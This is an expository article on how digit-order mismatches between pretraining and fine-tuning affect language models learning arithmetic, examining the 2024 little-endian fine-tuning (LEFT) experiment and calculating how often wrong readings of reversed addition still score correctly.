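# Pretraining format mismatch and wrong task readings in fine-tuned language models

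## Number formats, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model learns from text in two rounds, and the two rounds may write the same thing in different ways. Suppose a model has trained on a great mass of ordinary text, where 583 means five hundred and eighty-three, and someone then trains it further on lines like this one:

721+654=385

The line 721+654=385 is false as ordinary arithmetic, because 721+654 makes 1375. It is 127+456=583 with each number written backwards. Other lines in this format don't show that the digits are reversed. For example, 321+654=975 is 123+456=579 backwards but is also correct as written, so a model that misreads the format and uses ordinary addition still gets it right. Zhang-Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse That Number! Decoding Order Matters in Arithmetic Learning*, suggested that a model might misinterpret its task in this way for a while, which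 would explain why their addition and subtraction results improved along differently shaped curves.

The two digit orders have names from computer engineering. Big-endian notation puts the most significant digit first, as ordinary text does. Little-endian notation, which many papers call the reversed format, puts the least significant digit first, so 583 becomes 385. Zhang-Li and colleagues keep the minus sign in front, writing −256 as −652. A format mismatch occurs when the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data use different conventions.

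In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight frontier models and found that they solved addition almost perfectly but used thousands of tokens of written reasoning for a single harder calculation, such as multiplication or division. Addition is still a useful test case because a program can check every answer, and a person can work out by hand which problems a wrong rule would still get right.

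### Two rounds of next-token prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text produced by a program called a tokenizer. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, it picks one of these tokens, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text.

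The first round, pretraining, does this on a very large and mixed body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 2, the model family used in the 2024 experiment, on two trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The procedure doesn't single out arithmetic. A model learns sums because they occur in the text, and in ordinary text they are big-endian.

Fine-tuning, the second round, continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of examples of one task. The procedure is usually still next-token prediction, now applied to the answer. For the prompt "721+654=" and the answer "385", with one token per digit, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible, summed over all the examples:

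log P(3 | 721+654=) + log P(8 | 721+654=3) + log P(5 | 721+654=38)

The training loss is a sum with a separate term for each digit, so a rule that predicts only some of the digits still lowers part of the loss, though confident mistakes on the other digits raise it a lot. Each term is computed with the correct earlier digits given, whereas in a test the model has to continue from the digits it wrote itself, even if they are wrong.

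Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. A common method that takes less is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of that name. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. If W₀ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, it holds about 151 million numbers. If B has two columns and A has two rows, together they hold 49,152. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and still matched or beat full fine-tuning on their tasks. Even when their scores are equal, the two methods may still learn different things. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that they produce weight matrices with very different structure.

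For a format mismatch, the differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning matter less than their shared starting point, the pretrained model. In LoRA, the matrix B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the first predictions are exactly those of the pretrained model. Full fine-tuning starts from the same weights. With either method, the model first responds to "721+654=" as it learned to treat such strings in pretraining.

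### How tokenizers cut numbers

Most tokenizers learn their tokens from data. Byte pair encoding, the most common method, starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This method splits numbers inconsistently. Singh and Strouse (2024) showed in *Tokenization counts* that some three-digit strings have their own token in GPT-3's tokenizer and others do not, with no clear pattern. Many later tokenizers split numbers by a fixed rule instead.

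| Rule | 1234567 | The same number reversed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 | 7 · 6 · 5 · 4 · 3 · 2 · 1 | Llama 2, Qwen-3, Gemma-2 |
| Groups of three from the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 765 · 432 · 1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2 |
| Groups of three from the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 7 · 654 · 321 | Trinity Large |

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues how most of these tokenizers handle numbers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the grouping from the right. Anthropic does not show where its tokenizer splits text, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) counted tokens for increasingly long strings of digits on two Claude models in September 2026. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and at every third digit after that. Groups of three from the left would produce that pattern.

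Where the tokenizer splits a number can matter a good deal. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (March 2023 versions) additions such as 8302080+3529456=11831536. When the numbers are split from the left, the first addend begins with the token 830, which counts ten-thousands, while the answer begins with 118, which counts hundred-thousands. Commas at the thousands force splits from the right, so the tokens line up by place value. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9. Other separators, such as the hash sign, worked about as well, so the gain did not come from the familiarity of commas.

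When each digit is its own token, reversing a number only rearranges the same tokens, so comparing the two orders mostly tests the effect of order. With three-digit tokens, reversal produces different tokens. For example, 123 becomes 321, and nothing in the tokens themselves shows that they contain the same digits. Reversal also changes how the tokens line up with place values. A tokenizer that groups digits from the left always puts the units, tens and hundreds of a long reversed number in its first token, but it doesn't align ordinary numbers this consistently. Grouping from the right aligns ordinary numbers and misaligns reversed ones. An experiment that reverses the digits for a model with three-digit tokens therefore changes more than their order. Llama 2 avoids this problem because it splits every number into single digits.

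### Why digit order matters

A carry is the 1 that passes to the next more significant place when two digits, plus any carry already due, sum to 10 or more. Because of carries, addition normally starts from the least significant digit. Without them, two numbers of equal length can be added from either end. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes this carry-free operation in its benchmark as "digit add", in which 12345 and 34567 give 46802.

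Ordinary addition starts at the least significant digit. In 147+255, the units sum to 12, which gives 2 and a carry of 1. The tens sum to 4+5+1=10, which gives 0 and another carry, and the hundreds sum to 1+2+1=4, so the answer is 402. A model that writes in big-endian order, with the most significant digit first, has to produce the 4 before it has written the units, even though the 4 depends on them. If the second number were 252, the answer would be 399 and the first digit would be 3.

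*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) states two lemmas about digit order in addition. Any procedure that outputs a sum starting from the most significant digit needs access to all the digits of both numbers before it writes anything. A procedure that starts from the least significant digit can produce each digit using only the two digits in the current place and the carry from the previous place.

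The written answer does not show the carry, but a model can recover it from the operands and the digits already written, as Zhang-Li and colleagues assume in their argument for the reversed format. For example, in the reversed problem 721+654=, suppose the digits 3 and 8 are already written. The second column holds 2 and 5, which sum to 7, but the answer digit is 8, so a carry must have come in from the first column. Since 7+1 is less than 10, no carry goes into the third column, and the last digit is 1+4=5.

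Models seem to manage addition in big-endian order partly by approximation. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token. On three-digit sums, the models' leading digits fitted a crude rule: take account of only the next column to the right, and guess if its digits sum to 9. By the paper's calculation, this rule should get 97.4 per cent of leading digits right, close to the models' 94.6 to 98.0 per cent. But that calculation treats all nineteen possible column sums as equally likely. Random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, which puts the rule's accuracy nearer 95 per cent, so the match is looser than it looks. Better evidence comes from purpose-built sets of problems, where the leading-digit errors were concentrated in the sets whose middle digits sum to 9.

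The advantage of the reversed format is easiest to see in a model without pretraining, where no format mismatch is possible. Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer of about 10.6 million weights from random starting values on sums of up to three digits. With ordinary answers, its accuracy levelled off slightly above 85 per cent, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it reached perfect accuracy at around 2,500 examples. For a pretrained model, the reversed format also makes the computation easier, but the notation is unfamiliar, and experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

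### Reversing the answer, or everything

"Reversed format" refers to two different tasks in this literature. Lee and colleagues reverse only the answer, so 128+367=495 becomes 128+367=594. Zhang-Li and colleagues also reverse the operands, so the same sum becomes 821+763=594. Both formats let the model write the units digit first and have the benefit that the lemmas describe.

Reversing only the answer and reversing the operands as well have different effects on a model that ignores the change. If only the answer is reversed, the operands keep their pretraining meaning, so the model computes the right sum but writes it in the wrong order. Its output is correct only when the sum reads the same in both directions, as in 121+232=353. If the operands are reversed too, the model adds the wrong numbers, but its output is still correct whenever the operands have equal length and no column produces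 a carry. A result from one version is weak evidence about wrong interpretations in the other unless someone works out where the two tasks overlap.

### Readings and scores

Here, a reading is a rule from input to output that fits a model's behaviour on a task. A model that answers 1375 to "721+654=" fits the ordinary big-endian reading. The term describes the model's behaviour, not the computation that produces it. Behaviour on a few problems may fit several readings. For example, the answer 975 to "321+654=" fits ordinary addition, fully reversed addition and addition without carries.

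A shortcut reading is a wrong reading of the task that still gives the right output on some of the data. Ordinary addition is a shortcut reading of the fully reversed task, because it gets 321+654=975 right. The share of examples it gets right depends on the lengths of the numbers and how the experimenter samples them.

A discriminating example is a training or test item on which two readings give different outputs. For example, 721+654 gives 385 under the reversed reading and 1375 under the ordinary one. The readings can differ even without a carry. In 21+654 no column reaches 10, but the reversed reading gives 864 (12+456=468, reversed) and the ordinary reading gives 675, because the numbers have different lengths and the reversed reading aligns them on the left, while the ordinary reading aligns them on the right.

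Exact match is the share of answers that are correct in every digit, and digit accuracy is the share of single output digits that are correct. If the right answer is 385 and the model drops the carry and writes 375, the answer fails on exact match but gets two digits out of three on digit accuracy. Digit accuracy needs a rule for comparing numbers of different lengths. Yang and colleagues line up whole numbers at the least significant digit and count missing digits as errors. In little-endian text, the least significant digit is on the left. If 1375 and 385 are both written this way and lined up on the left, the answer 1375 matches 385 in no position. If they are lined up on the right, as ordinary numbers would be, it gets two digits out of three.

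## The little-endian fine-tuning experiment of 2024

Zhang-Li and colleagues wanted to teach a language model arithmetic from as little training text as possible. Their method, LEFT (Little-Endian Fine-Tuning), starts from Llama-2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights that learned arithmetic from big-endian text, and fine-tunes it on problems in which every number has its digits reversed. Only one paragraph of their paper discusses the idea that a model can misread reversed arithmetic.

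The format mismatch arises only because LEFT starts from a pretrained model. A later survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), wrongly describes LEFT as a method for addition only that needs a model trained from scratch, and credits it to the wrong research group. LEFT also covers subtraction and multiplication.

### Data and methods

Zhang-Li and colleagues generated 5,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems for each operation. The longer number in each problem has between 5 and 12 digits, with each length equally common. They do not specify the length of the shorter number. No pair of numbers appears in both the training and test sets. Every method received the same problems, so the methods differ only in how they write the numbers and the working.

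LEFT reverses the digits of the operands, the answers and any intermediate results, and keeps the minus sign in front. For addition and subtraction, the model writes the answer directly. For multiplication, it first writes out intermediate working, called a scratchpad, which it learns to produce during fine-tuning. LEFT is compared with four methods that all use big-endian numbers. In End-to-End training, the model writes only the answer. Chain-of-Thought, Scratchpad and Scratchpad-Detailed add working, and Scratchpad-Detailed adds by far the most.

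### The argument from complexity

Zhang-Li and colleagues support the reversed format with a count of input combinations. Let aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ be the digits of the two operands and the answer, with i = 0 for the units. In addition, cᵢ depends on the operand digits from the units up to place i. That makes 2(i+1) digits with ten possible values each, or 10^(2i+2) combinations. Summing over all places from 0 to n gives the complexity of big-endian order:

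C_big = 10² + 10⁴ + … + 10^(2n+2) ≥ 10^(2n+2)

In little-endian order, the model has already written the digit cᵢ₋₁ when it reaches place i. If it can recover the carry from aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁ and cᵢ₋₁, it needs only those three digits and the current pair, aᵢ and bᵢ. Five digits have 10⁵ combinations, whatever the place:

C_little = 10⁵ + 10⁵ + … + 10⁵ = (n+1) · 10⁵

Zhang-Li and colleagues give the bound as n · 10⁵. It should be (n + 1) · 10⁵, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion. For two 12-digit numbers, n is 11, so there are at least 10²⁴ combinations, compared with a corrected bound of 1.2 million.

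The derivation assumes that both numbers have the same length. More seriously, it measures the size of a lookup table, and a model that has learned a rule for carrying doesn't need a separate entry for every pair of numbers. Small models can learn such a rule in ordinary digit order. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 transformers of two to four layers from scratch on big-endian problems, mostly with 5 to 15 digits, and added extra examples with long chains of carries. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions. They had around 10 million weights, while five-digit addition alone has 10¹⁰ questions, so they can't have memorized the answers.

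The count also describes the worst case. Yang and colleagues point out that the next column to the right is usually enough to tell whether there will be a carry, since only a digit sum of 9 leaves it uncertain. With random digits, looking two columns ahead is enough in 99 per cent of cases. Sums like 44445+55556=100001, where the first digit of the answer depends on the units, are "extremely rare".

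Yang and colleagues conclude that reversing numbers helps mainly by lining up the digits, and only slightly by making carrying easier. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch and found that adding leading zeros to ordinary numbers, which also lines up the digits, worked about as well as reversing them.

The two counts also differ in that the little-endian count relies on the digits already written, while the big-endian count leaves them out, even though they are useful in that order too. In 147+255, once the model has written the 4, it can work out that the tens produced a carry. The tens digits sum to only 9, so a carry must have come in from the units, and the next digit is 0. This reasoning settles every column whose digits sum to 9, except the leftmost, but doesn't help with the others.

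The count leaves out an extra step in subtraction. In LEFT's subtraction format, the minus sign comes first, so the model has to decide which number is larger before it writes any digit. Reversal doesn't simplify this decision, which usually depends on the most significant digits, and those come last in each reversed operand. The rest of the answer also depends on the decision. Quirke and colleagues note that 325−129 gives +196 and 325−329 gives −004, and that the two cases need opposite differences in every column.

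### Accuracy on the three operations

In the main experiment, each method trained one model on all three operations together. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Method | Digit order | Working | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-End | Big-endian | None | 63.3 | 32.3 | 0.0 | 494,815 |
| Chain-of-Thought | Big-endian | All operations | 88.0 | 83.5 | 8.2 | 4,938,148 |
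| Scratchpad | Big-endian | All operations | 94.8 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 5,747,670 |
| Scratchpad-Detailed | Big-endian | All operations | 99.8 | 97.3 | 52.8 | 10,995,191 |
| LEFT | Little-endian | Multiplication only | 98.8 | 95.9 | 88.5 | 3,040,616 |

LEFT averages 94.4 per cent accuracy, 11.1 points above Scratchpad-Detailed, and uses 28 per cent as many training tokens. Most of the lead comes from multiplication. On addition and subtraction, LEFT is slightly behind, with 12 wrong sums in 1,000 against 2 for Scratchpad-Detailed, but it used about 321,000 tokens on these two operations, compared with 6.19 million.

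End-to-End training is the closest comparison for digit order because, like LEFT, it uses no written-out working for addition and subtraction. It used about 309,000 tokens for these operations, almost the same as LEFT, but scored far lower. The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reversal, because LEFT's multiplication examples contain millions of tokens of written-out working, including many little-endian additions, and the End-to-End model wasn't trained on any such working. Zhang-Li and colleagues also trained addition and subtraction separately, which removes this advantage, and the reversed format still scored higher.

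The End-to-End scores reflect how little data the model had. *Goat* (Liu and Low, 2023) fine-tuned the older and smaller LLaMA-7B on about a million arithmetic problems in ordinary digit order. Without writing out intermediate steps, that model solved 97.8 per cent of eight-digit additions and 96.8 per cent of eight-digit subtractions. LEFT reached similar scores with 5,000 examples per operation, so its model had mostly overcome any trouble the unfamiliar notation caused by the end of that training.

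Each accuracy figure comes from 125 test problems of one length and operation. Addition accuracy is at least 97.6 per cent at every length tested. Subtraction accuracy varies between 92 and 100 per cent with no clear trend, and is lowest for the shortest numbers. Only multiplication gets clearly worse with longer numbers, falling from 93.6 per cent at 5 digits to 76.8 per cent at 12.

### The multiplication ablation

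In LEFT, the written steps for multiplication follow the schoolbook method, starting from the units digit. To multiply 23 by 45, the model computes 3×45=135, keeps the 5 as the units digit of the answer and carries the 13. It then computes 2×45=90 and adds 13 to get 103. Putting the 5 after 103 gives the answer, 1035. In the training text, all these numbers are written backwards, so 135 appears as 531 and the answer as 5301.

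Zhang-Li and colleagues trained models on multiplication alone to separate the effect of this working from the effect of digit order. They measured accuracy after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data:

| Setting | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad-Detailed, big-endian | 24.9 | 32.6 | 39.3 | 4,805,000 |
| LEFT's working, big-endian | 24.2 | 42.8 | 52.7 | 2,719,000 |
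| LEFT's working, little-endian | 61.1 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 2,719,000 |

The last two rows use the same problems and layout and differ only in digit order, so comparing them gives the paper's cleanest evidence that reversal itself helps a pretrained model. Without intermediate working, the model failed to learn multiplication in either digit order.

Reversed numbers are already far ahead after one epoch, so any slow start caused by the mismatch is over by then. A misreading is probably less likely to persist in this task, because the working shows the digit order at every step and products such as 3×45 usually involve carries.

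### Error counts and attention maps

Zhang-Li and colleagues looked for the first error in the working of each wrong multiplication answer. In Scratchpad-Detailed they found 417 errors in intermediate calculations, including 140 in multiplying by a single digit and 236 in adding the result to the running total. LEFT made 77 errors in the single-digit multiplications and 22 in the running total. The difference is much larger for the running total, where the model has to add two long numbers. However, the two methods also lay out their working differently, so digit order may not explain the whole difference.

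When trained on all three operations instead of multiplication alone, Scratchpad-Detailed's score rose from 39.3 to 52.8 per cent, while LEFT's fell from 91.6 to 88.5 per cent. Zhang-Li and colleagues suggest the opposite, that addition practice carries over to multiplication in LEFT but not in Scratchpad-Detailed.

Zhang-Li and colleagues also examined the fine-tuned model's attention weights during addition. These weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one. In layer 14, some of the weights connect each answer digit with the operand digits in the same column. In layer 22, the pattern suggests that the model attends to the previous column, which it would have to do to recover the carry. They take this as proof that the model does recover the carry.

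Attention maps can't prove that, because they show where information could flow but not whether the answer depends on it. Quirke and colleagues tested their own models more directly by inserting internal activity from one problem into another, so that only the deciding carry changed. Only the affected answer digit then changed, and control swaps had no such effect.

The maps also come from a model that had finished training and could add reversed numbers, so they can't show how a model treated those numbers after training on only a few examples, which is when a misreading would matter.

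### The explanation of the two curves

The remark about misreading comes from the experiment in which Zhang-Li and colleagues trained addition and subtraction separately. They compared both digit orders, with and without intermediate steps, and repeated the training with half and a quarter of the data. For both operations, models trained on reversed numbers without intermediate steps did best. For addition, including the steps made the results worse even when the digits were reversed. For subtraction, reversed digits gave much better results than ordinary ones, with or without the steps.

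Their plots also show that, with reversed digits and no working, subtraction starts poorly and then improves faster than addition. Zhang-Li and colleagues call the subtraction curve "smoother", but three training set sizes are weak evidence for that. They write that they "believe this could be related to the pretraining setting".

The explanation is that the model has learned big-endian arithmetic and may at first treat the reversed numbers as ordinary ones. It can still get some answers right this way, because digit order has little effect when nothing carries. In subtraction, the most significant digits usually determine whether the answer is negative, so a model that misreads the digit order gets the sign from the wrong digits.

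For example, 436−521=−85 becomes 634−125=−58 in the reversed format. A model that reads 634−125 in the ordinary way gets 509, which has the wrong sign and the wrong digits. On this account, subtraction starts badly because misreading the format rarely gives the right answer. It then improves faster because a model that gets few answers right by misreading is less likely to keep misreading. Zhang-Li and colleagues add that a model pretrained on little-endian numbers might do better still.

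It isn't entirely clear which misreading they have in mind for addition. They describe the model as "aligning the numbers with the leftmost digit", but that is the correct way to align reversed numbers, whose units are on the left. They may mean ordinary addition, which aligns the units on the right. Or they may mean that the model aligns the numbers correctly and then carries in the ordinary direction, towards the left. The paper has had no revision since Zhang-Li and colleagues posted it on 9 March 2024, so there is no later wording to settle the question. The two versions lead to different answers:

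| Reversed problem | Correct answer | Ordinary addition | Left-aligned, carrying to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 321+654 | 975 | 975 | 975 |
| 721+654 | 385 | 1375 | 1375 |
| 21+654 | 864 | 675 | 864 |
| 28+654 | 835 | 682 | 934 |

When the numbers have the same length, the two misreadings give the same answers. When the lengths differ and there is no carry, ordinary addition fails, while left alignment with the wrong carry direction still works. The second misreading fits the wording better but is a less natural effect of pretraining. Ordinary text has taught the model to align numbers on the right, so the model would have to have learned the new alignment from the fine-tuning data while keeping the carry direction from pretraining.

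The curves are also weaker evidence than the explanation suggests. They plot accuracy against the number of training examples, and each point is a separate model at the end of its training, so "in the beginning" means a model trained on a quarter of the data. If a model misread the task for its first hundred steps and recovered before the end, these curves wouldn't show it.

Subtraction's faster improvement may not need a special explanation either. With the full data, both operations come close to the maximum, at least in the joint experiment. If subtraction starts lower and ends nearly as high, it has to improve more over the same range of data, regardless of why it started lower.

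Subtraction could start lower for reasons unrelated to reversed digits. In the End-to-End results, where the numbers are in ordinary order and there is no mismatch, the model solved 63.3 per cent of additions but only 32.3 per cent of subtractions.

One reason may be that pretrained models often leave out the minus sign. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained models on ordinary big-endian problems. Qwen3-8B solved almost all the additions but only about 57 per cent of the subtractions, and nearly all its failures were on problems with negative answers. The models often found the right digits but omitted the sign. OLMo-2-13B got 3.7 per cent of the negative answers right, but almost 96 per cent if the sign is ignored. Instruction-tuned versions of the same models mostly scored above 90 per cent on these problems, so models can learn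 to write the sign. A model that begins fine-tuning with this weakness would at first do badly at subtraction in either digit order.

The model's wrong answers could show which explanation is right. On 634−125, a model that reads the numbers as big-endian writes 509, while one that reads them correctly but drops the sign writes 58. For addition, a model that misreads the numbers would do well on problems without carries and give predictable wrong answers to many of the others. Zhang-Li and colleagues don't report wrong answers by type for the models trained on less data, and their analysis of first errors covers only multiplication.

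A comparison with a model pretrained on little-endian numbers would test the role of pretraining more directly. If pretraining on big-endian numbers causes the slow start in subtraction, the slow start should shrink or disappear in such a model. Zhang-Li and colleagues didn't train one, and they list this as a limitation of their study.

The explanation also assumes that the misreading succeeds much more often in addition than in subtraction, but the paper gives no figures for either. The misreading can succeed in subtraction too. For example, 975−321=654 is correct as written and still correct when every number is reversed, giving 579−123=456.

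## How often a wrong reading gives the right answer

Arithmetic determines how often a misreading gives the right answer when random numbers are added or subtracted, so the contrast that Zhang-Li and colleagues assume between the two operations can be checked. The percentages below are original calculations unless a source is credited. Each is the score a model would get if it followed a rule perfectly, so it limits how much of a real model's accuracy a misreading could explain.

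### Four readings of a reversed addition

Suppose every number in an addition has its digits reversed. A model could treat the problem in at least four ways:

- Reading A, the correct one, lines the numbers up on the left and carries to the right.
- Reading B is ordinary addition. It lines the numbers up on the right and carries to the left.
- Reading C lines the numbers up on the left, as it should, but carries to the left.
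- Reading D lines the numbers up on the left and drops every carry.

B and C are the two possible meanings of Zhang-Li and colleagues' remark about alignment. D is the simplest rule for a model that has learned which digits belong together but not what to do when their sum reaches 10.

| Problem as written | A: correct | B: ordinary | C: left-aligned, carrying left | D: left-aligned, no carries |
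|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321+654 | 975 | 975 | 975 | 975 |
| 721+654 | 385 | 1375 | 1375 | 375 |
| 32+654 | 974 | 686 | 974 | 974 |
| 65+56 | 121 | 121 | 121 | 11 |
| 47+385 | 756 | 432 | 855 | 755 |

The four readings give four different answers to 47+385 but the same answer to 321+654. A carry doesn't always expose a misreading. For example, 65+56 involves carrying, but readings B and C still happen to give the right answer, because 121 is the same in both directions.

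Psychologists ran tests of this kind on schoolchildren long before anyone ran them on language models. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, studied systematic errors in written subtraction, which they called bugs. To attribute a bug to a pupil, they had to show that it predicted both which problems the pupil would get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers, and that it reproduced the pupil's answers to an entire test. Random slips rarely meet that standard. If a model answered 1375 to 721+654, 686 to 32+654 and 432 to 47+385, those answers would be better evidence that it had read the task as ordinary addition than the mere fact that it got all three wrong.

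Correct answers can also be evidence of a wrong rule. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, includes an invented pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column and never borrows. This rule reproduces all eight of the pupil's answers, including two that are correct because the problems need no borrowing. The tutor is supposed to use those two as evidence for the rule rather than set them aside.

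Readings other than these four are possible. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier one-layer model, trained on ordinary addition, that carried a 1 only from columns whose own two digits summed to at least 10. It answered 555+446 with 0901 instead of 1001, because the tens digits sum to 9 and reach 10 only with the carry from the units. The model still scored 99 per cent. A shortcut can therefore be almost perfect, but the misreadings of reversed addition are far less accurate.

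### Sums without carries

All four readings agree when the numbers have equal length and there are no carries. The share of such problems is easy to calculate if the digits are random.

Two random digits from 0 to 9 can form 100 pairs, of which 55 sum to 9 or less. The chance of no carry is therefore 0.55. *On adding a list of numbers (and other one-dependent determinantal processes)* (2009) gives a general formula for any quantity of digits in any base, and for two decimal digits it yields the same figure. The most significant digits are a special case, because a number doesn't begin with 0. They can form 81 pairs, of which 36 sum to 9 or less, so the chance is 36/81 = 4/9. For two n-digit numbers, the share of sums without a carry is

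(4/9) × 0.55^(n−1)

which comes to 13 per cent for three digits, 4.1 per cent for five and 0.06 per cent for twelve.

For reading D this share is exact, since dropping a carry always makes the next digit wrong. Readings B and C also give the right answer on a few problems like 65+56. When the two numbers have equal length, this happens only if every column sums to 0 or 11 and the first and last columns both sum to 11. Such problems make up 0.8 per cent of two-digit additions but fewer than one in 100,000 five-digit ones, so they hardly matter here.

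A number that ends in 0 begins with 0 when reversed, so 120+340=460 becomes 021+043=064. A model doing ordinary addition might write 64 instead of 064. If it always drops such zeros, the five-digit figure falls from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent.

Unequal lengths make a much bigger difference, and they affect the readings in opposite ways. Ordinary addition lines up the wrong digits, so it can succeed only if carries happen to correct the error. Among all 810 reversed problems that add a one-digit number to a two-digit one, this happens only in 99+2=101.

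Readings C and D line up the right digits, and they do better when one number is short, because fewer columns can carry. If the shorter number has m digits and the longer one has more, the chance of no carry is

(1/2) × 0.55^(m−1)

The factor 1/2 comes from the column containing the shorter number's leading digit. That digit ranges from 1 to 9 and the digit it is added to ranges from 0 to 9, and 45 of the 90 possible pairs add up to less than 10. Adding a one-digit number to a longer one therefore produces no carry half the time, and adding a two-digit number produces none 27.5 per cent of the time.

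In the table, "mixed lengths" means that the shorter number is equally likely to have any length from one digit up to the length of the longer number. All figures are exact-match percentages.

| Digits in the longer number | Equal lengths: B, C or D | Mixed lengths: B | Mixed lengths: C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 30.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 13.8 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 9.3 |
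| Average for 5 to 12 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 13.9 |

The bottom row applies to Zhang-Li and colleagues' data, but the lengths of their shorter numbers are unknown, so the possible counts vary widely. With equal lengths, about 56 of their 5,000 training additions would fit a misreading and the rest would contradict it. With mixed lengths, about 690 would fit reading C, but about 10 would fit ordinary addition. If both numbers were drawn at random by value, about 82 per cent of the pairs would have the same length, so the results would be closer to the equal-length column.

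The remark that a model can misread addition and "still achieve some level of performance" is therefore true in a weak sense. One per cent of right answers is very little. Fourteen per cent is more substantial, but it requires a model that has already learned to line up reversed numbers, which is a good part of the new format.

The choice of training problems can also raise the score of a wrong reading. Lee and colleagues noticed that random three-digit additions usually have one or two carries, and balanced their training set so that problems with zero, one, two and three carries were about equally common. In a fully reversed version of such a set, reading D would be right on about 25 per cent of the problems, against about 17 per cent for random numbers below 1,000. Balancing helps give a model enough examples of the rare cases, but here it would also add examples that fit the wrong rule.

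Varying the length of the numbers is a good test for a misreading, because a model's accuracy is much less likely to match the misreading's predicted score by accident at several lengths than at one. With numbers of equal length, each extra digit multiplies the score of B, C or D by 0.55, so a model relying on one of them should lose nearly half its remaining accuracy with every digit. In a similar comparison, Baeumel and colleagues calculated how the accuracy of their one-column lookahead rule should decline as more numbers are added together, and found that the models' accuracy on the leading digit declined similarly.

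### Partial credit in the training loss

Unlike exact match, the training loss improves when an answer is partly correct. A model with no information about a digit spreads its probability evenly over all ten values, for a loss of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per digit. If the model can determine the digit except for a possible carry, only two candidates remain, and giving each a probability of one half reduces the loss to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

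In 721+654=385, where the units digit comes first, the columns sum to 13, 7 and 5. Nothing can carry into the first column, so its digit must be 3. Without knowing the carries, the second digit could be 7 or 8 and the third could be 5 or 6. A model that guesses evenly between these options has a total loss of 2 bits, compared with almost 10 bits for guessing all three digits at random, so it has removed four-fifths of the loss without learning how to carry.

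The true frequency of carries is close to one half. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) describes John Holte's finding that the carries in a sum of random numbers form a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each carry depends only on the carry before it. For two decimal numbers, the chance of a carry is 0.45 after the first column, 0.495 after the second and 0.4995 after the third. A formula in *Carries, shuffling, and symmetric functions* (2009) gives a long-run value of exactly one half. An unknown carry therefore leaves almost one bit of uncertainty in every column after the first.

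For long numbers, a model's loss can be far below the level of guessing even though it almost never gets a whole answer right. On twelve-digit sums, a model that adds each column correctly but can't determine the carries has an average loss of about 0.92 bits per digit, 72 per cent lower than if it guessed every digit. If it picks the eleven carries into the later columns at random, it will get them all right once in 2,048 attempts. Reading D similarly gives just over half the digits correctly, but fewer than one whole answer in 1,600.

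This partial credit goes to a model that is unsure about the carry, though, and not to one that firmly believes in a shortcut. Suppose the model gives probability p to the digit without a carry and 1−p to the digit with one, and that a carry occurs half the time. The expected loss is

½ log₂(1/p) + ½ log₂(1/(1−p))

The average loss is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 1.74 bits at p = 0.9, and 3.33 bits at p = 0.99, which is about the same as guessing among all ten digits. Training on reversed sums should therefore push a model away from a confident version of reading D and towards adding the columns correctly while splitting its probability between a carry and no carry.

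Ordinary addition gets less credit than that. Its first output digit is the most significant digit of the wrong sum, but the correct first digit is the units digit of the right sum. When the numbers have equal length, these digits match in only about 35 per cent of problems. The first digit is also the easiest part of a reversed sum because it needs no carry. A model that confidently answers with ordinary addition will therefore incur a heavy loss at the first digit on most problems. This loss quickly provides evidence against reading B, and a model that aligns the columns correctly can achieve a much lower one.

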